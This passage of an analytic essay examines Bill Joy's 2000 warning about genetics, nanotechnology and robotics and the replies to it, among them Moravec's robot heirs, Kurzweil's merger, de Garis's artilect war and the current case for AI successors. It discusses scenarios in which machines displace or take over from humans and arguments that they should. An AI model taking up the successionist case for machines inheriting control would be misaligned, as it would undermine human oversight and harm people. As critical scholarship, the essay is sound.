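# Does the future need humans? Bill Joy's question and the successionist replies

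## Joy's warning and his proposal to give up dangerous research

Succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to AI systems or other nonhuman beings, whether or not humans survive. It raises both the ethical question of who should control the future and the predictive question of who will. A successionist holds that succession, at least of the right kind, would be acceptable or good. Many others hope to avoid it through alignment, which means making AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend. Humans might also become the successors. In a merger, human bodies and minds gradually join with machines, so humans change rather than being displaced. Uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

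These ideas reached a wide public in April 2000 through Wired magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans extinct or obsolete, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous research. John Markoff (2000) noted in The New York Times that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy, by contrast, was cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large maker of workstations and servers. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student and had later worked on the Java programming language.

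Joy dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told the philosopher John Searle that humans would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had previously thought of such ideas as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and reading it left Joy sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

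### The argument

The three technologies Joy called GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) can all produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus can spread from a single release, and so could a "replicator", a molecular machine that builds more of itself from whatever lies around it. Nanotechnologists already used the term "gray goo" for the case in which replicators consume the living world.

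Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons required large programmes. For genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), Joy wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", so a small group or even one person might cause harm that once took a state. Companies were competing to develop these technologies for profit, and nobody was able to stop them. Joy compared this to the development of the first atomic bomb. Physicists had joined that project because they feared Hitler would build a bomb first, but they continued after Germany surrendered, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum.

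Joy did not think people could defend themselves against these technologies instead. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, and that shields against robotics and genetic engineering would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. He also rejected emigration into space, because it would abandon most people and those who left might well take the problem with them. He concluded that relinquishment was "the only realistic alternative".

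Joy's argument depends heavily on his claim about the danger of shields, but he gives it little support. He generalises to genetics and robotics from an analogy with missile defence and a worry about autoimmunity. Vaccines, sanitation and disease surveillance are also shields, and they are plainly less dangerous than epidemics. "Knowledge alone" is an overstatement too, since reading a published genome does not give someone the skills of a virologist. Both objections leave room for a weaker argument that attack may get cheaper faster than defence does, and that a single failure to stop something that copies itself could be enough to cause a disaster.

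Joy took his estimates of the risk from other people. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a risk of nearly half, and added that people had always accused him of optimism. Neither figure rests on a record of past cases, because there is none, and Leslie's is higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument, which holds on statistical grounds that people should be reluctant to believe they are among the very earliest humans who will ever live. The figures are worth little as probabilities, but Joy needed them only to show that informed people, one of them an enthusiast, thought the danger was large. Newspaper coverage was less restrained. *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (Garreau, 2000) described Joy as suggesting "something like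 extinction" within two generations.

### Three harms, and the drift into dependence

Joy does not clearly separate three harms that call for different replies. The most obvious is mass killing, either by a terrorist with an engineered disease or through a laboratory accident. Nobody in the debate defends that outcome, but people disagree about how likely it is and how to prevent it.

Displacement by superior machines is different because it requires no plague and perhaps no violence. Joy took this scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. A successionist can accept this prediction but deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe.

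The third harm is the loss of humanity through uploading (Joy's word was "downloading"). He thought it likely that the resulting robots "would in no sense be our children", but gave almost no argument for this. The philosopher Max More complained about this in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling Joy's remarks on the subject "frustratingly offhand". More spoke for the Extropians, an early organised group of transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits.

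The passage on displacement that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Kurzweil had quoted it in his book and named Kaczynski only on the next page. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but still felt that his reasoning deserved an answer.

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than humans can, and he considers two possibilities. In one, people let the machines make the decisions. They delegate because the machines decide better, and they delegate more as society grows more complicated, until the decisions that keep everything running are beyond any human's competence. Kaczynski does not suppose that humans would choose to hand over power or that machines would seize it. But people would come to depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". In the other possibility,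 a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anybody else's labour. It might exterminate the majority, lower the birth rate until the majority dies out, or look after people as owners look after domestic animals.

Rule by an elite is not strictly succession, since some humans stay in charge. The drift into dependence is succession, and it is hard to resist at any particular step because each act of delegation is an improvement by the standards of the people who delegate. But people can depend on a system without obeying it, as a modern city depends completely on its electricity grid without being governed by it. Kaczynski's argument therefore also requires that people lose the ability to judge and correct what the machines decide, and his only reason for expecting this is growing complexity. People might keep that ability, perhaps by using some machines to check others.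 Whether they can is still an open question, and a good part of alignment research is about it.

Joy's remedy does not fit the drift into dependence on machines well. A treaty against replicators would not stop it, and neither would a scientist's refusal to work on weapons. Stopping it would require a decision not to build such capable machines, or a lasting rule about which decisions they may make, and both go well beyond anything Joy spelled out.

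### How relinquishment was meant to work

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made unilaterally and without preconditions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the policy into a treaty. Joy was interested in the reasoning behind the decision, which was that such a weapon takes enormous effort to create the first time but rogue states and terrorists can then copy it easily, so a country that develops one does the research for its enemies.

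Relinquishment would have to be verified, which Joy conceded would be hard. Verification is harder when forbidden work is difficult to tell from legitimate work, and GNR research does not divide neatly into civilian and military parts, as nuclear research more or less did. He wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, with inspectors examining computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to disclose their secrets in exchange for new intellectual property protections, and everyone would lose some privacy. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on violations, "even at high personal cost".

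The 1972 convention is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and went on to run a large secret weapons programme. A state that renounces germ warfare also gives up little that its citizens want, whereas GNR research promises cures and fortunes. Joy recognised this problem. He told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in the commercial development of these technologies, a view that is hard to reconcile with his proposal. His essay also did not list the knowledge that people should forgo. Reiss (2003) raised the omission in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview for Wired, and Joy replied that with a set of solutions the article "wouldn't have been as striking". He had published a short list of suggestions in The Washington Post soon after the essay, and wished that more people had noticed it.

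### The critics

Kurzweil accepted nearly all of Joy's diagnosis but disagreed about how much research to give up. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he reported that he often ended up defending Joy in debates against people who thought the dangers were technically impossible. But he argued that nanotechnology is the natural result of miniaturisation, and that thousands of unconnected projects are moving towards it, so there is no single programme to cancel. He thought a ban on the whole field would deprive cancer patients of treatments and drive the work underground, where terrorists "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". He proposed fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs while continuing research in the field.

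One example is a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should renounce machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another is the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture," in which replicators must get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server because they don't carry their own. A runaway population therefore stops growing once the server stops transmitting.

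Kurzweil argued that defences can keep up, citing the computer virus, a self-copying program that had not existed a few decades before. He estimated that the damage from viruses was well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill by saying that this helps his case, because people release them more freely and respond more casually than they would with anything lethal.

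That reply does not go far enough. A network that goes down can come back up, so average damage is a fair measure of the problem. With a lethal replicator, the worst single case matters, and the average is a poor guide to it. Joy added in the Reiss interview that it was only luck that no one had yet sent round a virus that wiped people's disks. The broadcast architecture also binds only those who adopt it, and Kurzweil granted that it is impossible in ordinary biology, the nearest of the dangers on his own timetable. Still, the two men were closer than the exchange suggests. Kurzweil attacked the "wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research", but Joy had written of certain kinds of knowledge and had never drawn the boundary. Kurzweil described the disagreement as one about granularity.

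More rejected the proposal outright. His first objection was that it was unworkable, because six billion people would not all agree to give up technologies with huge medical and military value, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. He also argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because only the scrupulous would disarm. He concluded that open societies should speed up their research and build defences first.

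Joy's strongest answer is the reasoning behind the American decision on biological weapons. When knowledge is what others lack, a responsible laboratory that races ahead may end up supplying it to them. The strength of this answer depends on whether others would have made the discovery anyway, which varies from case to case. More is right that abstaining gains nothing if they would have, but when the work is difficult and few can do it, abstaining delays the discovery.

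More's second objection was ethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may avert an infinite loss. By the same reasoning, relinquishment is a good bet if it would greatly reduce the risk of extinction and sacrifice little. More denied both premises. He thought relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding globally, and that it would leave people to go on dying of curable disease and old age, which he called the "serial extinction" of humanity.

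Relinquishment would do real harm by delaying cures, and Joy never estimated how much. He can reply that extinction would take away the future patients along with the cures, so a fairly small reduction in the risk could outweigh a long delay. This reply holds only if relinquishment does reduce the risk, which depends on whether it is workable. Joy and More also disagree about values, which further evidence would not settle. More said he would reject relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". Joy thought people should consider utopias other than near immortality, and took from the Dalai Lama the view that love and compassion matter more than material progress or the power of knowledge.

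*A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, by John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2000), argues that Joy's picture of the future leaves people out. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. In the 1950s futurists promised a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators, accidents and treaties followed. Brown and Duguid's longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), recalls that experts in 1974 expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century; the actual number was about 100. Genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until consumers and farmers turned against it. Brown and Duguid also pointed out that anything that replicates depends on its surroundings. A virus that kills too quickly runs out of hosts, and artificial replicators would at first be weak and depend on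 special laboratory conditions, which people can control.

Brown and Duguid's history is good, but the social forces in it worked on large, visible targets, such as a reactor that protesters can find or a seed company that shoppers can boycott. Protests and boycotts have little effect on a few people with a genetic sequence and a lab bench, the case that worried Joy most. The point about environments is more reassuring for nanomachines than for pathogens, because a pathogen's environment is the human body. Brown and Duguid also counted warnings among the social forces that slow technology down, and said that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the futures they predicted. By that account Joy's warning was one of those forces too, so they cannot fault him for speaking out.

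The remaining objection was that the machines would not arrive. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that hardware was improving exponentially but denied that software was keeping up. He argued that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". Over ten years his laptop had become far faster, but indexing his files had gone from taking an hour to taking all night. He foresaw "a planet of helpdesks" rather than a robot takeover. *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a column in MIT Technology Review, also argued that faster machines are not necessarily more intelligent, just as moving your arms faster does not make you brighter. It advised waiting until more than imagination supported the danger.

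Joy mostly agreed about software, which he had spent twenty years failing to make as reliable as he wanted, but he drew the opposite conclusion. If engineers habitually overestimate their designs, that is a reason to expect a powerful technology to go wrong. Unreliable machines can still do plenty of harm, and an engineered plague doesn't require an intelligent machine. The advice to wait suits dangers that give warning and allow a second attempt.

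### The forecasts of 2000 in late 2026

Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, was "quite likely within the next 20 years". That period ended in 2020, and nobody has built one. He also expected electronics made from single molecules to become enormously lucrative within the decade, which did not happen either. Brown and Duguid judged better when they said that this kind of nanotechnology existed only as designs, with no route to practical systems.

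Joy predicted the growth of computing power well, though partly for the wrong reasons. He expected that by 2030 industry would be mass-producing machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Those computers performed very roughly a billion arithmetic operations a second. Each chip in today's AI data centres performs about a million billion, at the low precision that AI programs require. These chips are expensive, specialised parts, and they are made of silicon, which Joy had expected would need replacing from about 2010.

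He was less consistent about what the power would bring. In an October 1999 talk, printed in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), he said only that artificial intelligences might exceed humans "within the next century". In the essay, he wrote that intelligent robots could exist by 2030, and that it would then be a "small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. The 2030 date for intelligence looks much more plausible than the small step, because robots have progressed more slowly than programs and no robot manufactures its own offspring.

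The sceptics' confidence that machine intelligence was far off now looks mistaken. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science had come hardly any closer to a machine that could match a five-year-old at learning, using language, showing common sense or dealing with other people. Large language models, programs that learn from vast quantities of text, now converse on almost any subject, follow long arguments and write working software, all far beyond a five-year-old's abilities. Children still learn from far fewer examples, so part of the comparison stands, but the claim about language is no longer true. Brown and Duguid also reported with approval that experts at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five.

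Lanier had said that humans showed no sign of being able to write software that could start machines on the road to superintelligence. He was right in the sense that nobody wrote, line by line, the programs that overtook the five-year-old. Engineers instead trained large neural networks with more and more data and computation, which is close to the hope he mocked. These systems are still brittle in that they make confident mistakes, and their makers cannot fully explain or predict what they do. This is closer to Joy's worry about overestimated designs than to Lanier's planet of helpdesks. Joy had ranked runaway copying inside computer networks as a nuisance, much less serious than copying in the physical world. That ranking now looks doubtful, because anyone with access and enough hardware can duplicate the files that make up a trained AI system.

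### What Joy said later

In 2003 Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written, although Wired had chosen the title. He opposed centralised government schemes and wanted scientific communities to police themselves, with international bodies promoting ethical conduct. He thought markets would not restrain dangerous research because they do not price in catastrophes. He had also drafted two books to follow the essay but was holding back the second, a book of prescriptions, because he was not satisfied with them.

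Two years later, in *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) condemned the American government for publishing the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed some 50 million people. They wanted scientific organisations to agree on limits to such publications, with the full sequence going only to researchers who could give security assurances. They also called for a crash programme of defences against biological threats. The limits on publication are fine-grained relinquishment applied to a single genome. The defence programme commits Joy to building a shield, five years after he had called shields against these technologies unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. The two also conceded that building the virus from scratch would be difficult, though far from impossible.

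By 2017 Joy was working on batteries and clean energy. He told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself*, that the really dangerous nanotechnology was now genetic, because it is compatible with human biology and can therefore be contagious. He also saw clear dangers in AI. "I don't know how to slow the thing down", he said, so he had decided to spend his time making things that people need.

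## Replaced or transformed: robot heirs, merged humans and human nature

Two futures are easy to confuse in this debate. In one, machines take our place, and humans die out or live on without power. In the other, people alter their own bodies and minds until they are no longer recognisably human, and nobody has to die. Both can happen if some people transform themselves and then push aside those who don't.

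Hans Moravec, the roboticist from whom Joy took his picture of displacement, thought the difference between being replaced and being transformed was partly one of description. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he wrote that once machines can reason like humans, humanity will have "produced a worthy successor, or transcended inherited limitations and transformed itself", depending on your point of view. He had used the same words in *The Age of Robots* (1993), long before the writer Daniel Faggella adopted "worthy successor" as a slogan.

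### Moravec's robot heirs

In a passage from *Robot* that Joy quoted, Moravec compared competition between robots and humans to an episode in the history of mammals. South America was once cut off by sea and had pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems moved in and eliminated almost all the pouched species within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that superior robots would do the same to us in a completely free market.

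Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, disputed Moravec's biological argument at a Stanford debate in April 2000, where Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec also spoke. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Kelly points out that most new species fit in among the old ones, because creating a niche is easier than taking an occupied one. Most extinctions have other causes, such as climate change. Moravec's example is also less clear-cut than he suggested, since dozens of opossum species still live in South America and one has spread as far north as Canada. But Kelly's rule is reassuring only if robots and humans need different things, and Moravec's robots would need matter, energy and space, as we do.

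Moravec expected some limits on the free market, at least at first. He imagined robots running farms and factories while people earned their living by amusing one another. Robots don't buy entertainment, so money would pile up with the companies' owners, and the entertainers would soon have nothing to spend on food. Voters would respond by taxing the robot companies and paying out the proceeds as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Moravec called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

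Only humans would vote, and they would require every company's software to contain something like all of corporate law, so that the company would have no desire to cheat. Further clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue and would break up any company that grew too large. Moravec had few qualms about keeping far superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, Charles Platt objected that the extra clauses repaired failures in the original laws, and that the whole system seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and everything would depend on how well people wrote the laws.

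People would face limits too. A human who became an expandable robot could be very dangerous and, unlike a company, would have no built-in laws. Moravec would therefore let people on Earth perfect their biology within broad bounds, but anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to leave the planet. They would receive a severance payment and give up their legal standing as a human, including the vote and the pension. In space they would meet former companies, which had begun as research stations and were left unsupervised when their parent firms went bankrupt. Moravec called both groups Exes. They would continually redesign themselves and trade designs and skills. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and so might a person who stayed too long on Earth before joining them.

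In Moravec's scenario, the retirement ends when the machines in space have used up the resources around them and turn to Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions", he told Platt, though he expected the takeover to be swift and painless, and the machines to be curious enough about their origins to recreate us in simulation. His premises make it hard to see any other ending, because he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's tame, heavily taxed economy. He suggested that the lawful companies could form a planetary defence, but on those assumptions it would fall further behind every year.

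### What the parent analogy assumes

Moravec told Platt that "the robots will be a continuation of us" and no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of adults. He gives his reasoning in *Mind Children* (1988), excerpted on organism.earth. Humans inherit both genes and a growing stock of culture, stored in brains, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain and improve themselves, that culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Robots are children of our minds because they inherit this culture. The computer scientist Richard Sutton still uses the parent analogy in arguing for AI successors.

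The analogy works only if the machines inherit our values along with our knowledge, and Moravec said they would. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) quotes his prediction that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". He thought that whatever learns everything from us will resemble us, and that a reputation for decency is useful among immortals with perfect memories. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" he asked about former humans. But a good reputation is useful among those who can return a favour, and a human pensioner on Earth has little to offer an Ex. Moravec also expected Darwinian selection to work on the Exes' most basic principles, so in the long run the principles that help their owners survive and spread will last, whatever we first taught the machines.

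Michael Anissimov, in a comment quoted by Foresight Institute, made the more basic objection that a huge range of possible minds might lack the motivation to care about us. Kelly advised training robots to be good citizens before letting them go, as parents do with teenagers, but parents start with a child who already has human emotions.

Parents also need a reason to step aside. Most accept that their children will outlive them because they are going to die anyway and the children don't hasten their deaths, but a species has no fixed lifespan. Moravec's answer was that sooner or later we will face something we cannot survive in our present form, such as an asteroid, an incurable disease or an unstable sun. That is a good reason to have descendants elsewhere, but not to let them have the Earth. Most people will also have had no part in making the robots, so their position is roughly that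 of neighbours, who have no duty to move out for somebody else's children.

Moravec claimed that he only wanted people to have a choice, starting with whether to buy a housecleaning robot. He also told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people", as evolution is. Millions of separate purchases could well produce a successor to humans without anyone having chosen that outcome.

### Kurzweil's merger

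Kurzweil hoped that humans and their heirs would never separate. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) proposed scanning the brain, modeling its several hundred regions and running the models on computers. He expected a thousand dollars to buy the brain's computing capacity by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. He predicted that nonbiological intelligence, though derived from biological intelligence, would dominate it by 2040 or 2050. Meanwhile, people would add the same technology to themselves. He agreed with Lanier that our destiny is in our hands, but he counted our technology as part of "our hands".

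In his essay for Extropy Institute, Max More found this more plausible than what he called Moravec's "apartheid of human and machine". He argued that if people absorb each advance in computing as it arrives, through implants and sensors and through the organisations they work in, no separate population of machines gets far ahead of them. The machines "become part of us", so humans have no rival to fear.

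This depends on people absorbing machines as fast as the machines improve, and so far they haven't come close. Language models run without being connected to anyone's brain, while brain implants are still medical devices for a few patients. The models learned mostly from human writing, not from brain scans, which makes them look more like Moravec's heirs to human culture than like extensions of particular people. Merger might catch up, perhaps with help from AI, but the machines More wanted us to absorb already operate separately from us.

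Joy had asked his friend Danny Hillis, who had built one of the most powerful supercomputers of its day, about Kurzweil's scenario. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. Joy was not reassured. If we download ourselves into our technology, he asked, "what are the chances that we will thereafter be ourselves or even human?" The question raises two doubts, that the being in the computer might be somebody else with my memories, and that it might be me but no longer human.

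### One neuron at a time

As a high-school student, Moravec argued with a classmate about replacing a person's neurons one by one. Suppose a woman of seventy has a disease that is slowly killing her brain cells. Each month a surgeon replaces one percent of them, about 860 million neurons, with devices that receive and send the same signals. After the first month she is still herself, since people survive strokes that do more damage. Because every device does exactly what its neuron did, she keeps telling the same stories and quarrelling with her sister about the same things. After a hundred months she has no living neurons left. If she ceased to exist along the way, it is hard to say in which month.

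Moravec would say that it never happened. He expected that a person could survive the replacement of "every part of body and brain", because the person is the pattern and the pattern is intact. Kurzweil similarly argued to Lanier that computers can already emulate a neuron or a cluster of neurons, and asked where Lanier could draw the line as the emulations grew larger. But he admitted that no instrument can detect another being's experience. John Searle, who had told Kurzweil that robots could not be conscious, can reply that the woman's behaviour might continue while her experience faded, until an unconscious machine was insisting that all was well. Even if Joy granted that she survives, his other doubt would remain, because a being that does not age and that others can pause or copy is not living a human life.

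Being unable to answer "in which month?" does not prove that nothing changed. There is no day on which a child becomes an adult, yet adults are not children. The philosopher David Chalmers identified a different problem with the idea that experience fades. Halfway through, the woman would sincerely report bright colours while seeing dim ones, and nothing in her thinking would reveal the mistake.

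If the surgeon had cured the old neurons and reassembled them in another body, two women would have a claim to be the original, and they could not both be her. This did not bother Moravec, who suggested that voters might allow one copy of each emigrant to remain on Earth, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". His suggestion makes sense if what matters is that the pattern continues somewhere, but it is little help to a woman who wants to know which of the two she will be.

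A bigger difficulty for supporters of merger is that they do not want exact replacement. The example works because each device copies its neuron, but Moravec wrote of "superior" substitutes, and Kurzweil emphasised that electronics are ten million times faster than the brain. A woman thinking at that speed would get through a year of thought in about three seconds. If the surgeon also gives her a perfect memory and removes her bad temper, her brain no longer does what it used to do, and the argument depended on its doing so. She may still be the same person, since people survive great changes of character. But gradual replacement no longer shows that she is, and Joy's doubts are strongest here.

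### De Garis and the war over artilects

Max More thought that merging humans with machines would prevent a confrontation between them. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, who directed an artificial-brain project in China, argues that it would bring one nearer. He calls machines of godlike intelligence "artilects" (artificial intellects) and expects humanity to divide over whether to build them. Cosmists want to build them, and Terrans are opposed because artilects might exterminate us. Cyborgists want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and some of them hope that if everybody does so, there will be nothing left to fight about.

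De Garis thinks his estimates of computing capacity rule this out. He credits the brain with 100 billion neurons, each with 10,000 connections carrying about 10 bits a second, which makes 10^16 bits a second. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom and switched in a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) would process 10^40 bits a second. A speck a trillionth of that size would still process a trillion times as much as the brain it was attached to, so almost all the activity in such a head would take place in the machine part. Terrans would therefore see "little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect", and would take every new Cyborgist as a sign that time was running out. They would plan to strike while they could still win, and the Cosmists, foreseeing this, would arm themselves first.

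The small biological part of a merged human might still set the aims, even if the machine part does most of the processing. But a Terran has no way to check this from outside. De Garis has found a gap in More's strategy, since merger does nothing to reassure the people who refuse it.

His forecast of a war that kills billions late this century is much weaker. In an early statement reproduced in the online post *Artilects & stuff*, he called it "almost inevitable". He gets the death toll by extrapolating from three earlier conflicts: the Napoleonic Wars, at 1 million dead (most estimates are several times higher), the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. The toll grew 2.5 to 5 times in the roughly 25 years between the world wars, so the same method applied in 1945 would have predicted a war with well over 100 million dead by about 1970, which did not happen. The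 trend also provides no evidence that this particular quarrel would start a war, since it concerns only how many people a great war might kill.

De Garis also cites votes at his talks, where audiences split roughly evenly on whether to build artilects. But people who attend such talks don't represent humanity, and he noticed that most of them were, like him, deeply ambivalent, which is far from being ready to kill. He also expected engineers to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, and no handheld device comes close. He did better on politics. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989, De Garis (1990) predicted that such machines would become the main issue in global politics, which seems much less eccentric now than it did then.

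### Human nature and human limits

De Garis's Terrans mostly fear extermination. Bioconservatives, who want to protect human nature from radical technological change, make arguments that would apply even if nobody were in danger.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave the best-known argument against re-engineering human nature in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). People differ enormously in talent, looks and strength, yet we hold that they have equal rights. Fukuyama thinks equal rights require something that everyone shares beneath these differences, which he calls Factor X. He identifies it with the whole combination of reason, moral choice and emotion typical of our species and based in our genes, rather than with any single ability such as reason or language. If some people re-engineer that nature, he argues, they no longer share it with everyone else, and the basis for treating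 everyone as equals is gone. Joy had briefly made a similar point, warning that dividing ourselves into "several separate and unequal species" would threaten the equality on which democracy rests.

Transhumanists reply that rights never depended on a shared nature of this kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that a society can recognise the dignity of both humans and posthumans, much as societies have extended full rights to groups they once excluded. A genius has no more right to life than anyone else, so it is unclear why an enhanced person would have more. Fukuyama's account also has trouble with people who lack some typical human abilities, such as those with severe brain damage, because he does not want to weaken their rights.

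The reply works as an argument about what rights people ought to have, but Fukuyama was also predicting what the strong will do, and the transhumanists answer that prediction less well. Moravec's own scenario weakens their case. In it, humans deny the vote to minds far better than their own, people who convert lose their legal standing, and humans survive afterwards only as long as the Exes leave them alone.

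The environmental writer Bill McKibben worried that genetic engineering would take meaning out of life. In *Enough* (2003) he describes running a marathon, which matters to him because it strains his body and he might fail. If runners were engineered not to tire, he argues, the race would lose its point. He thinks much of life gets its meaning from such limits, including mortality. He adds that a child whose parents had chosen her genes for running could never be sure whether her love of it was her own. In his view, children can rebel against their upbringing but not against a design present in every cell.

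Transhumanists answer that new abilities bring new limits. A runner who never tires can attempt something harder, and people who live to eighty don't find life emptier than their ancestors who died at forty. Moravec thought we had already played out most of the interesting scenarios in "the same old human soap opera", and that a transformed humanity would have better stories. Max More wanted to use technology to "debug human nature" by removing destructive impulses left by evolution. McKibben has not shown that our present limits are the right ones. His point about the child is harder to answer, because although nobody chooses her own genes, getting them by chance is different from having another person plan them.

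That objection doesn't apply to an adult who freely chooses to merge with a machine. McKibben would reply that the choice won't stay free, because those who decline will lose out to those who accept. Moravec's talk at the Stanford debate, reproduced on organism.earth, gives this some support. He recalled a 1980s slogan from American industry, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate", to illustrate why nobody could stop these technologies.

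### Torres on "AI successionism"

In October 2026 the philosopher Émile Torres objected to the name journalists had started to use for people who welcome machine rule. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the label covers only those who want autonomous machines, built from scratch, to replace us. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley dislike that idea but want posthumans, transformed versions of ourselves, to take over instead. Readers who know only the label will think these people are on humanity's side.

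Torres separates the coexistence view, on which ordinary humans live alongside posthumans, from the replacement view, on which posthumans replace them. Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes. This is Moravec's squeeze, with transformed humans in place of robots. The worry is serious, but uselessness alone does not rule out coexistence. Posthumans might keep some of our moral commitments, and Torres gives little reason to think they would lose all of them.

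The claim about how many people want this is harder to support. Torres relies on examples, some of which fit better than others. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that we must merge with machines to survive, and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but added that they carry risks. Neither called for ordinary humans to disappear, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never do so in public. Someone can want posthumans to exist and sincerely expect, perhaps mistakenly, that the rest of us will be fine.

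*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time when asked whether the human race should survive. He finally said yes, then asked for technology that would let you "change your heart and change your mind and change your whole body". The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner. One guest remembered the host marvelling that those present were the last generation who would need to think about biological reproduction, because they could upload themselves instead.

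Torres (2026) explains in *The Media Is Failing Us* that Torres belonged to the movement under attack from the inside between 2009 and 2019, and so knows its ideas well, but a former member's account of what others privately want doesn't show how many of them want it. The point about the label doesn't depend on that number. Control of the future can pass to beings who used to be human as well as to machines, and people who would rather stay as they are have reason to ask about both. Torres (2026) warns in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that many of us are becoming inured to the push to digitise everything, including ourselves. Hillis had told Joy to expect much the same, and was at peace with it.

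## The present case for AI successors, premise by premise

Hillis expected people to get used to becoming machines. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks they should be proud to hand the future on. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. Most of the present case for AI successors is either his or fits around his:

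1. Somebody will build AI more capable than humans, because nobody can stop everybody.
2. The more capable party ends up with the power.
3. Preferring human rule because it is human is mere prejudice, or else greater intelligence is the universe's next step.
4. So we should welcome succession and prepare for it.

The first two premises are predictions, and many people who dread the outcome accept them. Elon Musk, in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with The Economist, said he expects humans to have lost control within ten years. The third premise is a value judgement, and different people defend its two versions. Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, reportedly made the charge of prejudice, while the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Guillaume Verdon appeal to the cosmos. Sutton accepts the whole argument, though he relies more on the appeal to the cosmos than on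 the charge of prejudice.

### Sutton's version

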